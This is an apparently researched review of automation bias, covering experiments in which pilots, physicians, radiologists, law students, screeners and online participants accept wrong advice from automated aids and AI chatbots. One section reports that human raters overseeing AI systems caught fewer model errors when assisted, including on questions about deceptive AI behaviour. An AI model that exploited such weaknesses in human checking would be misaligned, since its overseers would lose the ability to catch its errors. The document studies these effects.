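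A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and others, which Jovchevski and colleagues also describe, is more convincing. Participants saw a partner's past choices in a game, judged how likely the partner was to cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Of those who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, but 44% did when given advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. Many participants therefore acted against their own reading of the partner's record because of the AI label.

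### Parasuraman and Manzey's model

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, combines complacency and automation bias in a single model centred on attention.

1. A user starts with some tendency to pay an aid little attention, which the model calls complacency potential. It depends on the aid (for instance, how reliable and how consistent it is), on the user's attitudes to technology, and on the situation, including the workload.
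2. When other tasks compete for attention, this tendency leads the user to take in less of the information that could contradict the aid. The user may leave a gauge unread, or look at it without processing what it shows. This may be deliberate or unconscious.
3. If the aid is right, the inattention does no harm. The user learns that careless checking has no cost, and becomes more complacent.
4. If the aid is wrong, the same inattention produces an omission or a commission error.
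5. If the user finds out about the error, trust falls and attention returns.

The third and fifth steps are feedback loops, one increasing complacency and the other reducing it. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that failures of the aid had stronger effects than good experiences with it. But if an aid rarely fails, a user can go through the loop that increases complacency hundreds of times before going through the other one once.

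The model explains why the same person may make both kinds of error. It also explains the review's conclusion that practice alone does not overcome complacency, since uneventful practice with a reliable aid makes people complacent. The review also concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices.

The model includes so many influences that almost any result fits it, but its individual predictions are easier to test. For example, Parasuraman and Manzey say that bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the user's analysis. Sarter and Schroeder had found this in 2001 with pilots whose aircraft were icing up. One aid showed pilots whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and another also recommended a response. When the information was wrong, pilots performed worse than they did with no aid, especially if the aid also recommended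 a response.

Manzey and colleagues did not find the same pattern. They gave three groups of 14 students different aids. The first aid only diagnosed faults, the second also recommended actions, and the third also carried out the actions once the student had approved them. Six students in the first group, seven in the second and five in the third accepted the wrong diagnosis. With groups this small, the study could have detected only a very large difference, so the result is very weak evidence against the prediction.

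### When checking is hard

People in the 1993 experiment monitored well when they had nothing else to do, but automation bias can also occur when a person has only one task. In a 2017 review, Lyell and Coiera collected cases from single tasks such as looking for cancer in medical images and interpreting electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity).

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a newer review by Romeo and Conti (2025), describes one such experiment by Bond and others. Thirty physicians interpreted ECGs, sometimes with an automated diagnosis, and had no other task to do at the same time. When the diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell from 85% to 42% among those training as cardiologists and from 86% to 27% among the others.

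Lyell and Coiera attribute such results to verification complexity, or how hard it is to confirm that an aid is working correctly. A glance at a display can confirm that a reading is in the normal range, but a physician checking an automated ECG diagnosis has to interpret much of the recording again. When checking is this demanding, people can run short of attention even without a distraction.

Verification complexity is different from the difficulty of the original task. A proposed route through a hard maze is easy to check if it is drawn on the maze, as it was in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Conversely, a doctor may find it easy to write a prescription but tedious to confirm that the drug won't interact with the patient's other medicines.

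The life-support experiment shows the effect on a small scale. Students opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when two were enough to verify a diagnosis, and 93.1% when they needed three or four. The most complex faults had two possible causes with similar symptoms, so students also had to intervene in the system and see how it responded. They completed 91.1% of the necessary steps for these faults. Students with the most automated aid skipped the most steps, usually opening the readings but leaving out the interventions that could have shown which cause was correct.

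People are less likely to complete a longer check, even if they are equally careful at each step. If a person has a 95% chance of doing each necessary step, and the steps are independent, they will complete a two-step check about 90% of the time and an eight-step check about 66% of the time.

In an experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, Lyell and others had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs in a simulated electronic system. Some students had decision support, software that warns about problems with a prescription, and its advice was sometimes wrong. The researchers also varied how complex the cases were and whether they interrupted the students. Compared with having no decision support, wrong advice increased omission errors by 33.3% and, in the simpler cases, commission errors by 65.8%. The researchers attributed the commission errors partly to students looking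 up less of the information that could have verified the advice.

These are large effects, though Jovchevski and colleagues don't give the error rates behind the percentages. The large rise in commission errors in simple cases is easier to explain if automation bias depends on how hard the output is to check rather than how hard the task is. Looking up a drug takes about as long for a simple case as for a complicated one.

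### Crews and second readers

Adding a second person to check an aid's output can reduce the number of errors caught, because each checker may relax when someone else is also checking. If two readers work independently and each catches 70% of the aid's errors, together they catch 91%. If their individual rates fall to 40%, together they catch only 64%, which is less than one reader catching 70%. The pair does better than that one reader only if each catches more than about 45%.

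Psychologists call this weakening of each person's sense of duty "diffusion of responsibility". Earlier research suggested that a partner could help or hurt performance. People often do better at familiar tasks when others are present, but they also tend to put in less effort when they share a task ("social loafing"). Harkins and Szymanski found in 1989 that people watching a screen for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

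Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether having a partner would reduce automation bias. Skitka also describes the experiment in the NASA report. The researchers used the same flight simulator and split 144 students into 48 two-person crews and 48 solo pilots. In each crew, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons. The researchers told the co-pilot to help monitor the instruments, and also gave the co-pilot 75 multiplication problems to represent a co-pilot's other duties.

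The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the events and followed 3.25 of the directives. Crews did no better than solo pilots on either measure.

If two monitors had worked independently and each had missed 31% of the unannounced events, the overall average, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time. Crews would then have missed about 0.6 events instead of 1.85. An experiment of this size would probably have detected a difference that large, but it might not have detected a small benefit.

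The result doesn't show that the students relaxed because they had partners. The multiplication problems took up some of the co-pilots' attention, and a co-pilot who noticed something still had to tell the pilot. Professional crews train to speak up, whereas these students had only just learned the task. A parallel NASA study found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots too, but it included no solo pilots for comparison.

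People can also hand responsibility to the aid itself. After the original experiment with solo students, Skitka asked those who had used the aid whether it had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Agreement correlated at 0.44 with omission errors and 0.66 with commission errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Of all the questionnaire items, this one correlated most strongly with commission errors. But the students answered after their flights, so we can't tell from the correlation whether they had felt less responsible at the time. Some may have simply followed the aid and adopted this explanation afterwards.

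A second reader who uses the same aid is in a similar position to the co-pilot. Both readers see the same wrong output, and each has two reasons to think somebody else has dealt with the problem.

### Effort or trust?

Researchers give two main explanations for automation bias, which Jovchevski and colleagues call the cognitive-heuristic account and the overtrust account. In the cognitive-heuristic account, people accept an aid's output to avoid the mental effort of searching for evidence. In the overtrust account, people rate the aid too highly, so they either see no need to look at other evidence or give it too little weight.

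The cognitive-heuristic account has the advantage of explaining why people follow an aid they have a low opinion of. Skitka's student participants underestimated their aid's reliability and still followed most of its wrong directives. Romeo and Conti describe a similar result from a 2021 experiment by Gaube and others, in which radiologists rated diagnostic advice as lower in quality when it supposedly came from an AI, but relied on it anyway. The account also fits a 2000 study in which Skitka's team found a weak correlation between belief in the superiority of computers and commission errors.

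A general belief in computers may be the wrong thing to measure, though, because a pilot could be sceptical about computers in general and still have great faith in one checklist. In the earlier experiment, students who said that following the aid had helped them respond more accurately made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.59).

Skitka's report is inconsistent about how students' estimates of the aid's failure rate related to their errors. According to the text, students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. The table of results suggests the opposite, because students who estimated a higher percentage of wrong directives made fewer errors, with a correlation of −0.44 for commission errors. If the table is right, students who thought the aid more reliable made more errors, as the overtrust account would predict, even though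 students on average underrated the aid.

People's expectations also support the overtrust account. Dzindolet and others found in 2002 that most people expected an automated aid to do substantially better than a human one at the same task. Klingbeil's game is stronger evidence because the participants had already studied their partner's record and formed a judgement, so following the AI's advice saved them hardly any further effort.

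Skitka tried to separate the explanations with written scenarios that required no search for information. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine plane, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported that engine 1 was on fire and recommended turning it off, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students first confirmed that they understood what each source recommended. They then made 18 choices, each with a different combination of computer reliability, gauge reliability and distance to the airport.

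Over the full set, the students showed no preference for the computer over the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), their average was 0.01, and they generally followed whichever source was more reliable. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear power station produced averages of −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they don't look at the other evidence, rather than because they look at it and discount it.

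The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. The scenarios saved students the effort of finding the contrary evidence, but they also told them exactly how reliable each source was. Someone who knows that the computer is right 50% of the time and the gauges 80% has no reason to overrate the computer. Both accounts therefore correctly predict that the bias will disappear.

A better test would give people the contrary evidence but not the percentages. Researchers could run it in the flight simulator, where the aid has a known error rate, and ask participants to state what the gauges show before they choose. If people still followed the aid when it was wrong, the effort of searching could not be the reason. If they stopped following it, it would be hard to explain by overtrust why they had followed it before. Another group would learn the aid's true error rate but still have to search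 for the evidence. If overtrust had been keeping people from checking, this group should check more.

In the car and nuclear scenarios, the computer sometimes reported a fault when the gauges showed nothing wrong, and sometimes the reverse. Students tended to follow whichever source called for action, which neither account predicts. In the car scenario, they did this when it was safe to pull over but not when they were in a dangerous neighbourhood. In the nuclear scenario, they did it most when failing to shut down the reactor might release radiation. The aids in the flight experiments generally prompted action when the gauges implied that none was needed. Some of the commission errors may therefore reflect a preference for acting over waiting, which would have been just as strong if a person had given the instruction.

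Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. They identified trust and task complexity as the main causes of automation bias, but concluded that trust does not explain it alone. In one study of dermatologists, trust accounted for at most 24.1% of the variation in how much they relied on the AI. In three of the experiments, participants showed no general bias towards AI advice and mostly accepted advice that agreed with what they already thought.

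The review can't show how much of the problem is due to effort and how much to trust. Its most common measure was how often people agreed with wrong recommendations, which gives the same score to a person who never looked at the evidence and one who looked and deferred. The more detailed experiments suggest that effort and competing tasks better explain why people never start a check or leave it unfinished, while trust better explains why they override evidence they have understood. Either explanation could apply to Manzey's 11 students, who opened every reading and still got the diagnosis wrong.

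The two causes can also reinforce each other. A clerk who skips tedious checks sees few of the aid's errors and may come to trust it more. If the checks later become quicker, the clerk may still skip them because they seem unnecessary.

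## Recent experiments on people who accept wrong AI answers

In the flight and life-support simulators, the aids dealt with faults that people had to act on. Someone who asks a chatbot a question can often admit that they don't know the answer instead. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether access to an AI assistant makes people less willing to do so.

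Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always leave a question blank or write "I don't know". Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose these questions because the model almost always got them wrong. People seldom write about such details, so a model that has learned mostly from text tends to make them up.

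The model answered live in the first experiment. In the others, participants saw recordings of its answers, which appeared automatically beside every question in the fifth. Some participants in the last three experiments earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| Experiment | "Don't know", without AI | "Don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
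|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 2 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 3, no bonus | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3, bonus | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 4, no bonus | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4, bonus | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 5, no bonus | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 5, bonus | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the groups without a bonus, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly on their own and 9.2% with the AI. In experiment 3, where people rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question, the average rating rose from 29.6 without the AI to 75.9 with it.

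The AI's answers replaced some right answers as well as admissions of ignorance. In experiment 4, for every 100 questions, people with no AI or bonus admitted ignorance on about 32, got 28 right and got 40 wrong. With the AI, the figures were 2, 11 and 87. Admissions of ignorance fell by only 30, so at least 17 of the 47 extra wrong answers replaced right ones. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that people abandoned answers they knew or could have reached. But some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, because the scoring was generous. It accepted "a car" for the vehicle that one character drives, and green, brown or blue for the turtle.

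Paying for accuracy helped a little. In experiment 4, where a reminder of the bonus appeared with every question, people asked for the AI's answer an average of 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3. They also admitted ignorance more often and got more questions right. But under the scoring rule, an answer was worth giving only if it had a better than even chance of being right, and most of the answers were wrong. Going by the averages, someone with the AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions and someone without it about 3 cents, while someone who left every question blank would have lost nothing.

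### What deliberately wrong advice can show

Participants who stopped saying "I don't know" trusted the AI more than its accuracy justified, but their trust may have been reasonable given the evidence they had. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that these participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. They got no feedback, and their experience with other assistants may have been good. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest of the six questions but often answered the others correctly. Someone who expected the AI to be right three times out of four should have been about 75% confident in its answer, and should have given it even when a mistake cost 10 cents.

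The experiments show that people who get a wrong answer and have no easy way to check it tend to accept it, feel confident about it and stop noticing that they don't know. The experiments can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, which depends on how often the AI is wrong about the things people ask. They also can't show whether people would be better off without the AI, because nobody in them got good advice.

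### When the same assistant is sometimes right

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people both right and wrong advice, so the harm from wrong advice can be compared with the benefit from right advice. They used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though 10 cents comes to mind first.

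In the first experiment, 359 people answered the questions in a laboratory, and about two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time.

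Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person deliberately gives part of a task to a tool such as a calculator. But the experiment recorded participants' answers, not how carefully they scrutinized the chatbot's, so a participant who thought hard about the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would also have counted as surrendering.

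The 79.8% also overstates how much the wrong advice changed, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that tempts people anyway. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right, compared with 71.0% when the chatbot's answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The chatbot figures include questions on which people never opened the chat. If wrong advice affected only the people who saw it, it reduced the number of right answers by about 27 per 100 consultations, a serious loss but much smaller than 80 per 100.

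Participants' confidence was 77.0% with the chatbot and 65.3% without it, and it was not significantly lower among those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot. In a second experiment with 485 people, Shaw and Nave set a 30-second limit on each question. The limit reduced accuracy but had no clear effect on how often people followed wrong advice.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they saw, against 20.0% in the comparison group, and followed correct advice slightly more often. Either the money or the feedback could explain this, since the feedback would have shown them that the chatbot was unreliable.

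Even so, wrong advice did no less harm compared with working alone. People with the bonus and feedback got 64.2% right without the chatbot and 45.5% when it was wrong, a gap of 18.7 percentage points. In the comparison group the figures were 42.4% and 30.7%, a gap of 11.7 points. The bonus and feedback improved people's reasoning generally, which also gave them more right answers to lose. (The figures for working alone rest on one question per person, so the two gaps may not really differ.)

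In the first two experiments, people who scored higher on a trust questionnaire were more likely to follow wrong advice. This fits the view that overtrust contributes to automation bias. But people answered the questionnaire after the task, so some may have judged their trust by how much they had just used the chatbot.

### Similar accuracy, fewer corrections

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, people with an AI assistant had a much lower catch rate than people without one, although their overall accuracy was about the same. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Many of the questions resembled the work of overseeing AI systems, such as deciding whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or a chatbot is being deceptive. The researchers took the most common answer among three raters for each question.

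In one form of assistance, raters saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short reason. The answers were in random order, and raters weren't told which one the model preferred. Raters' overall accuracy was 62.5% without this help and 61.7% with it. On questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, their accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with it.

Sonnet alone got about 347 of every 1,000 questions wrong. Unassisted raters answered 127 of those correctly and assisted raters 71, which is 56 fewer. On the 653 questions that Sonnet got right, assisted raters gave about 48 more correct answers than unassisted raters, which nearly made up for the loss.

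Showing raters alternative answers was meant to help them recognise when the model's preferred answer was wrong, but it seldom did. On questions about deceptive AI behaviour where the preferred answer was wrong and another listed answer was right, only 11% of the raters who chose from the list picked the right one, which is below chance. The raters never saw the model's ranking, so they can't have been deferring to it. The reason given for the wrong answer may have been persuasive, or the question may have misled both people and the model in the same way.

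The other form of assistance used Google's Gemini to split each question into parts and was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to the rater. With this help, raters' overall accuracy was 64.5%, slightly higher than without it, but on the questions that Gemini alone got wrong, their accuracy was 21.8%, compared with 36.2% without help. In a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts itself, so raters had few left to answer and mostly reviewed what it had written.

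The researchers warn that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect. They recruited raters for each condition separately, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In the set of questions about unsafe plans, for example, all the unassisted ratings came from only 11 people.

"Wrong" here describes the answer the model gave when it worked alone, which wasn't always the answer that raters saw. On two sets of factual questions, the model could search the web when working alone but not when assisting, so an assisted rater's mistake may have come from bad advice that the model would not have given with a search engine.

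The results of both papers fit a simple formula. If an AI is wrong with probability *p*, and access to it raises people's accuracy by *g* points when it is right and lowers it by *h* points when it is wrong, the overall change is

(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *h*.

The AI stops being a net help when *p* exceeds *g*/(*g* + *h*).

| | Gain when AI is right | Loss when AI is wrong | AI's error rate | Overall change | Break-even error rate |
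|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 25.2 | 14.3 | about 50% | +5.5 | 64% |
| Raters shown possible answers | 7.3 | 16.1 | 35% | −0.8 | 31% |
| Raters given questions in parts | 11.5 | 14.4 | 37% | +2.0 | 44% |

In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people did better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than with no chatbot. This doesn't make the chatbot a good one to use, because the calculation counts every error as equally harmful and assumes that people would rely on a more accurate AI in the same way. That assumption is doubtful, since people have often checked aids less when the aids were reliable.

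### Radiologists and other professionals

Professionals are often better than online volunteers at recognising a wrong answer in their own field, but not always by enough to keep them from accepting it. The best-known medical experiment is a 2023 study of mammograms by Dratsch and others. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. Each suggestion gave a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

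| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences presumably include the benefit of right suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people did 39.5 points worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but only 14.3 points worse than with no advice. According to the review, the study also used simulated advice, so it can't show how radiologists respond to a product they use every day.

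A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), did compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened blood vessels, in 20 brain scans. In some scans the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Among moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With so few readers, one unusually cautious person could have greatly affected a group's result. A higher rating also meant more suspicion, not necessarily a diagnosis.

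Experience helped in both studies, which only partly conflicts with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that experts are susceptible too, since very experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. In both studies, readers also had the evidence in front of them and nothing else to monitor, so those who knew what to look for had a good chance of seeing it. Experience may help less when people don't look at the evidence, as with the pilots who missed events their automation had not announced.

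In *EduPanel*, 12 experts rated 12 teaching videos before seeing an AI's ratings and reasons. They then recorded how far they agreed with the AI and could revise their own ratings. They noticed 44% of the errors planted in the AI's ratings but seldom changed their own. The small number of revisions is not necessarily worrying, because an expert who had already rated correctly had no reason to change that rating after noticing the AI's error. Of the ratings that experts did revise after seeing a planted error, 17% moved towards the error and away from the reference rating.

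More concerning, the experts missed more than half of the errors even though their instructions said "the assistant can be wrong—verify, don't copy". They caught large errors more often, noticing 29% of those that changed the AI's rating by two points on a five-point scale and 55% of those that changed it by four. They also caught errors that made a video look too good more often than errors that made it look too bad.

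The AI also identified a mistake in a biology video that all 12 experts had missed: the narrator put DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. When the researchers hadn't altered the AI's output, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw it. No group rated the same video twice without the AI, so some of that improvement may have come from the second rating itself. The researcher who set the reference ratings had also read the AI's comments. Against references based only on the experts' original ratings, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

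### Faster and more accurate court reviews

An experiment with court cases had a much better result. A court can issue a default judgment for the plaintiff when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. In debt-collection cases, the Superior Court of Los Angeles has to check that the plaintiff's documents meet more than a dozen legal requirements, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each case. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment entirely.

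They then built an AI assistant for this work and tested it with 66 law students. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, spending up to ten minutes on each. Students chosen at random had the assistant, which recommended whether to treat a requirement as satisfied and quoted passages to support its recommendation. These students could open the original page with the passage highlighted. Before the assistant made a recommendation, its software discarded any quotation it could not find in the case documents.

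Students with the assistant were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate per requirement and took 12.8 seconds less, about a quarter of the time. The largest gains were on facts buried in long documents. For example, accuracy on the date of the debtor's last payment and the time limit for suing rose from 78% to 88%. Of the 18 cases in which the plaintiff had asked for more than the original complaint allowed, unassisted students caught 11 and assisted students caught 17.

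The assistant still misled some students. When its recommendation was wrong, assisted students usually caught the mistake, but they tended to do slightly worse than students who had not seen the recommendation. The catch rate therefore seems to have fallen here too.

This result differs from the others largely because the assistant was usually right. Its accuracy on the seven requirements that the students reviewed ranged from 87% to 98%, with an average error rate of about 7%. If the raters who saw lists of possible answers had used an AI with that error rate, with the same gains and losses as before, their accuracy would have risen by between five and six points, about as much as the law students' did. The tasks are too different for this to explain the students' result, but it shows that overall accuracy can rise without better checking.

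The design probably helped the students catch most of the wrong recommendations. Each question was narrow, such as whether the complaint gave the date of the last payment, and written rules defined a satisfactory answer. Students could also compare a recommendation with the quoted passage in seconds, whereas someone who read that the turtle in *Momo* was purple would have had to find the film to check.

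Other research supports the idea that sources help. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review experiments on false information from AI systems and report that people rely less on wrong answers that come with sources or contain noticeable inconsistencies. Explanations without sources can increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Worledge and colleagues' own experiment can't show how much the quotations contributed, because they did not test their assistant without them.

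Quotations make it easy to check what the assistant found, but not what it overlooked. If the assistant quotes one document that gives a debtor's address and misses another that contradicts it, the quotation will still look correct. Assisted students caught 12 of 19 defects involving addresses, while unassisted students caught 13. A difference of one defect means nothing by itself, but a reader who checks only the quoted passages could miss this kind of defect.

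### Good advice that goes unused

In some medical experiments, people got too little out of a capable AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some could use a language model as well as their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those with the usual resources alone, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

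Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar result in an experiment by Bean and others on members of the public. People who used a language model to work out what was wrong with a patient did no better than people who used their ordinary resources, and worse than the model alone. In both experiments, people may have failed to use good advice, or they may never have received it because they asked the model the wrong questions.

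Evidence from real clinics is also less alarming than the mammogram experiment. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), researchers compared physicians' notes on patients who had used a chatbot before the consultation with notes on patients who had not. They found no statistically significant differences in how the physicians took histories, made diagnoses, ordered tests or planned treatment. The researchers took this as evidence that physicians weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, though if the chatbot had no influence on their decisions, even its good advice had no effect. The comparison also didn't separate right assessments from wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have handled a wrong assessment.

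### What people say about checking

Most of these experiments recorded people's answers but not whether they had checked anything. Marcoccia and colleagues, for example, don't know whether participants who rejected the AI's answer had looked it up elsewhere. Blanchard and colleagues compared 18 studies of people using AI or receiving advice from it. All 18 looked at whether people relied on the AI, but only six looked at whether they verified its output and only two at whether they doubted it.

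In a 2025 survey by Lee and others, cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, knowledge workers reported putting in less mental effort when using generative AI. Such answers help show how people see their own work, but they are a poor measure of how many errors get through. Two workers could both truthfully say that they check four out of five AI answers, yet catch very different shares of the errors. Suppose one opens the sources and finds 70% of the errors in the answers checked, while the other rereads each answer to see if it sounds right and finds 10%. The first worker catches 56% of all errors and the second catches 8%.

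People's general attitudes to AI are also a poor guide to whether they will accept a wrong answer. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. In another experiment, people found searching with a language model more satisfying than ordinary search, even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

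Asking about a specific decision may be more informative than asking about habits. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output and gave a reason for each change. When they changed the classification, they said about equally often that the output had shown them something they had missed and that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When they changed only how confident they were, they mostly cited trust in the AI rather than anything new in the image.

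## Inspection, screening and alert monitoring

In the mammogram experiment, each radiologist had 12 chances to notice a wrong suggestion among the 50 given. People who screen baggage, inspect nuclear sites or sort security alerts also use aids to look for signs of danger, but they rarely encounter a real threat. Missing one can be disastrous, and they may never learn that they missed it. The aid usually flags nothing, and that is also an output that can be wrong. When the software draws no frame on an X-ray image, for example, the screener can take that to mean the bag is probably safe.

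### Why rare targets distort trust

Suppose that an invented aid screens 100,000 items, of which 100 are targets. It flags 95 of the targets and 2% of the other 99,900 items, which adds 1,998 false alarms. Of its 2,093 flags, about 1 in 22 is real. Of the 97,907 items it doesn't flag, five are targets, or about 1 in 19,600. The aid is right about 98% of the items. (An aid that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9% of them, so overall accuracy is a poor guide here.)

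A screener who investigates 50 flags has a 10% chance of finding no targets. If the same screener passes 5,000 unflagged items, there is a 77% chance that none contains a target, and the screener would probably not find out if one did. A screener can therefore learn from experience to distrust the aid's alarms and still rely too heavily on the aid when it flags nothing.

Someone who believes that unflagged items are always safe overestimates the probability that they are safe by only 0.005 percentage points. Whether this matters depends on how much harm a missed target would do. If searching an item takes 10 seconds, searching all the flagged items takes about 6 hours, or 4 minutes per target. Searching the unflagged items takes 272 hours and finds at most five targets, which is at least 54 hours per target. That much work is well worth doing if the targets are bombs, but not if they are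 bottles of water.

Rare targets are also harder to find, with or without an aid. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. At 2%, they also decide more quickly that no target is there and look at fewer objects in each image.

Screeners get little feedback on their mistakes because real threats are so uncommon. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that many airports add images of fictional threats to the X-rays, partly for this reason. Developers of systems to detect insider threats also have few real cases to work with. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat*, Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025) note that there are too few known cases of insiders attacking nuclear facilities to test these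 systems properly. Buyers may therefore know little about how often such a system misses a threat.

### Planted errors in a search task

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, studied how people respond to an aid's misses and false alarms. Their work was partly for nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check that countries use nuclear material peacefully. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues report in *Evaluating The Cognitive Impacts Of Errors From Analytical Tools* that the safeguards department of the International Atomic Energy Agency has "zero tolerance" for misses by some machine-learning tools.

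*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) describes five experiments with online workers, who each earned $2. Each worker saw 120 images of ten grey letters on a cloudy background and had to say whether any letter was a perfect T. The other letters had an off-centre crossbar and looked more like an L.

In four of the experiments, a blue box marked the letter that a machine-learning system had supposedly identified as a T. In fact, the researchers placed the boxes themselves so that they could plant errors. They created false alarms by boxing an L in an image with no T, and misses by leaving a T unmarked. They warned participants that the boxes might not always be right, and gave them no feedback.

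In the first experiment, 37 people worked without boxes. They found about 74% of the Ts and classified 80% of the images correctly. In the second, 208 people had boxes that were right for 50% to 95% of the images. They classified 87% of the images correctly with the least accurate boxes and 97% with the most accurate. Even boxes that were wrong half the time seemed to help, though the second group also had better records on the platform than the first.

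But when the aid missed a T, its users were less likely to find the T than people who had no aid. The table gives catch rates for three levels of aid accuracy. In the third experiment, which had 587 participants, each of these groups saw only one kind of error.

| Experiment | Aid's error | Aid 70% right | Aid 80% right | Aid 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, mixed errors | False alarm | 94% | 97% | 89% |
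| Second, mixed errors | Miss | 66% | 67% | 52% |
| Third, one kind of error | False alarm | 78% | 74% | 64% |
| Third, one kind of error | Miss | 48% | 43% | 37% |

People caught false alarms more often than misses because they could check a false alarm by examining only the letter in the box, but had to search the whole image to catch a miss.

The response times suggest that people failed in different ways. Those who accepted a false alarm in the third experiment answered faster than those who rejected it, so they had probably not examined the letter. Those who overlooked an unmarked T took about as long as those who found it, so they seem to have searched and missed it. Telling people to check would help more with accepted false alarms than with missed Ts.

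The averages for false alarms also don't show how much people differed. Most people in the third experiment caught nearly all the false alarms, but some accepted nearly all of them. Five of the roughly 30 people whose aid was 70% right did this, as did 11 of the roughly 30 whose aid was 90% right.

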